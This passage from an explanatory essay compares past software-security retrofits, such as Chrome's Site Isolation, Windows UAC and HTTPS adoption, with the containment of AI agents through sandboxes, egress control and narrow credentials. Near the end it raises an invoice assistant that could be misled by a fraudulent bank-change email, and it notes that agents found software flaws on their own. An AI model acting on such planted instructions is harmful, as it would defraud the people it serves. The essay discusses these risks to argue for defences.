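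The change was difficult because the older code relied on direct access to every part of a page. Google's engineers wrote almost 450,000 lines of code. They also accepted a weaker boundary than earlier researchers had proposed. Different parts of the same site can still share a process, because a stricter rule could have caused problems for up to 13.4% of page loads.

Google introduced the change in stages. It first separated web pages from browser extensions, which affected only about 1% of page loads. It then let companies isolate a few important sites, and their staff reported at least 24 early problems. At each stage, Google turned the feature on for a fraction of users and compared them with the rest before extending it. Site Isolation became standard on desktop computers in mid-2018, almost ten years after the first sandboxes.

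It made Chrome use 9% to 13% more memory and increased page-loading time by less than 2.25%. Reis and colleagues work for Google, but their memory figures come from a comparison of equal-sized groups of real users, which is better evidence than most agent suppliers have published. The Chrome team accepted the extra memory use partly because of Spectre and Meltdown, newly discovered attacks that exploit how processors work and can leak data even from a browser without flaws.

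Site Isolation also restored some usefulness. Browser makers had responded to the new attacks by making the browser's clocks less precise and switching off a feature that some web applications needed. Another defence slowed certain programs by up to 15%. Once each site had its own process, Chrome could restore the precise clocks and the feature, and remove the defence that slowed programs. Claude Code's sandbox similarly restored some usefulness by replacing most permission requests.

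In the six months before Site Isolation launched on desktop, Google received nine reports of flaws that let one site read another's data. In the six months afterwards it received two, and Site Isolation blocked both. Those numbers are small, and the protection was incomplete because attackers could still target data that the new design did not cover. Researchers reported 14 flaws that exposed images, video or audio from other sites. PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code* quotes Oskov on later repairs to several features that a hijacked process could use to get around the boundary.

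Site Isolation came to phones later because they have less memory. According to Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, it reached Android in version 77, in September 2019, but only on phones with at least 2 GB of memory and only for sites where users log in. Devices with fewer resources therefore got less protection, much as the five-person firm may get less than a bank.

Google's control of Chrome mattered as much as the engineering, because it let Google deliver the new design in an ordinary update, without asking users to opt in or most websites to change anything.

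### Four other retrofits

Retrofitting went less smoothly on Windows. Many developers had written programs that relied on being able to change any part of the computer. User Account Control, which Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista in 2007, made programs run with ordinary rights and get the user's approval before changing the system. Users saw so many requests that they stopped reading them, as Claude Code's users later did, and Microsoft reduced the number in Windows 7 in 2009. The requests did more good by annoying customers, which led developers to rewrite programs to need fewer privileges. Microsoft reported that the share of sessions with at least one request fell from about half to about a third within roughly 18 months.

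Android users originally had to accept every permission an app requested or not install it. Android 6, released in 2015, let them grant or refuse sensitive permissions one at a time. Older apps could keep the old arrangement until their developers updated them, so in 2018 Google began requiring new apps and updates in its store to support recent versions of Android. Google could impose this requirement because most Android users get their apps from its store.

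No single company owned the web, so the move to HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, took longer. Netscape developed it in the mid-1990s, but for two decades many sites didn't use it, partly because the necessary certificates cost money and took effort to set up. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, began issuing free certificates automatically in 2015. In 2018, Chrome started to label all unencrypted pages "Not secure". According to Google, the encrypted share of pages loaded in Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. Free certificates and warnings from a few browser makers arrived at about the same time, and either alone would probably have achieved less.

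Android's developers took a different approach to memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. Such errors are common in programs written in C and C++. Google left most of the old code alone and wrote more of the new code in languages that prevent these errors, such as Rust. It reports that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024. New code contains a disproportionate share of flaws, so Google could make large gains without rewriting everything.

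| Retrofit | Time taken | Main cost | Who could force the change | What stayed exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's Site Isolation | Almost 10 years after the first browser sandboxes | Engineering work and 9–13% more memory | Google, through browser updates | Images and media, and many phones |
| User Account Control | 2 years from launch to a less intrusive version | Interruptions and rewritten programs | Microsoft, in new versions of Windows | The user's own files, which ordinary programs could still read and delete |
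| Android app permissions | 7 years to individual choice, then 3 to the store's rule | Requests to users and updates to apps | Google, through Android and its app store | Misuse of data by apps with permission |
| HTTPS | More than 20 years | Certificates and changes to websites | Browser makers, acting together | Users of dishonest sites, which can also use encryption |
| Memory-safe code in Android | At least 5 years, and unfinished | New tools and training | Google, for its own code | Older code and other kinds of error |

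The last column fits what happened with agents, because each retrofit blocked one route to harm and left permitted actions alone.

### Where the comparison fails

The earlier retrofits used boundaries that software could enforce without interpreting content. Chrome, for example, can separate two websites by their addresses. The invoice assistant, however, has to act on the contents of an email, and a genuine request to change a bank account can look exactly like a fraudulent one. The earlier retrofits therefore support using sandboxes, egress control and narrow credentials for agents much better than they support any rule about which messages an agent should believe.

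Agents also change much faster than browsers did. Google spent years adapting Chrome to a web whose basic rules stayed mostly the same. A firm that took as long to contain an agent would go through many models before it finished, and each new model might be better at finding gaps. Human attackers also had to find the flaws in Chrome that malicious websites exploited, whereas OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws in a package service on their own.

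Fast change can also help. Firms replace their agents often, whereas Android still contains old code because replacing it would take enormous effort. If suppliers built containment into every new agent, unprotected versions could disappear from ordinary business use within a few years, even if nobody repaired the old ones. Anthropic moved Cowork's tasks from users' computers to the cloud within nine months of launch, much faster than Google brought Site Isolation to phones.

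The lack of a single owner is a bigger obstacle. Google could change Chrome, and Microsoft could change Windows, but an agent may combine one company's model, another's harness and tools from a dozen others. OpenAI and Anthropic each control enough of their own products to act as Google did with Chrome. No company has that control over OpenClaw, so HTTPS is the better comparison. A cheap, nearly automatic containment layer could spread among OpenClaw users, much as free certificates helped HTTPS spread among websites, but someone would also have to put agents without it at a disadvantage. Banks, email providers and code-hosting services could do that by giving fuller access to agents that can prove they run inside limits, and narrower access to the rest.
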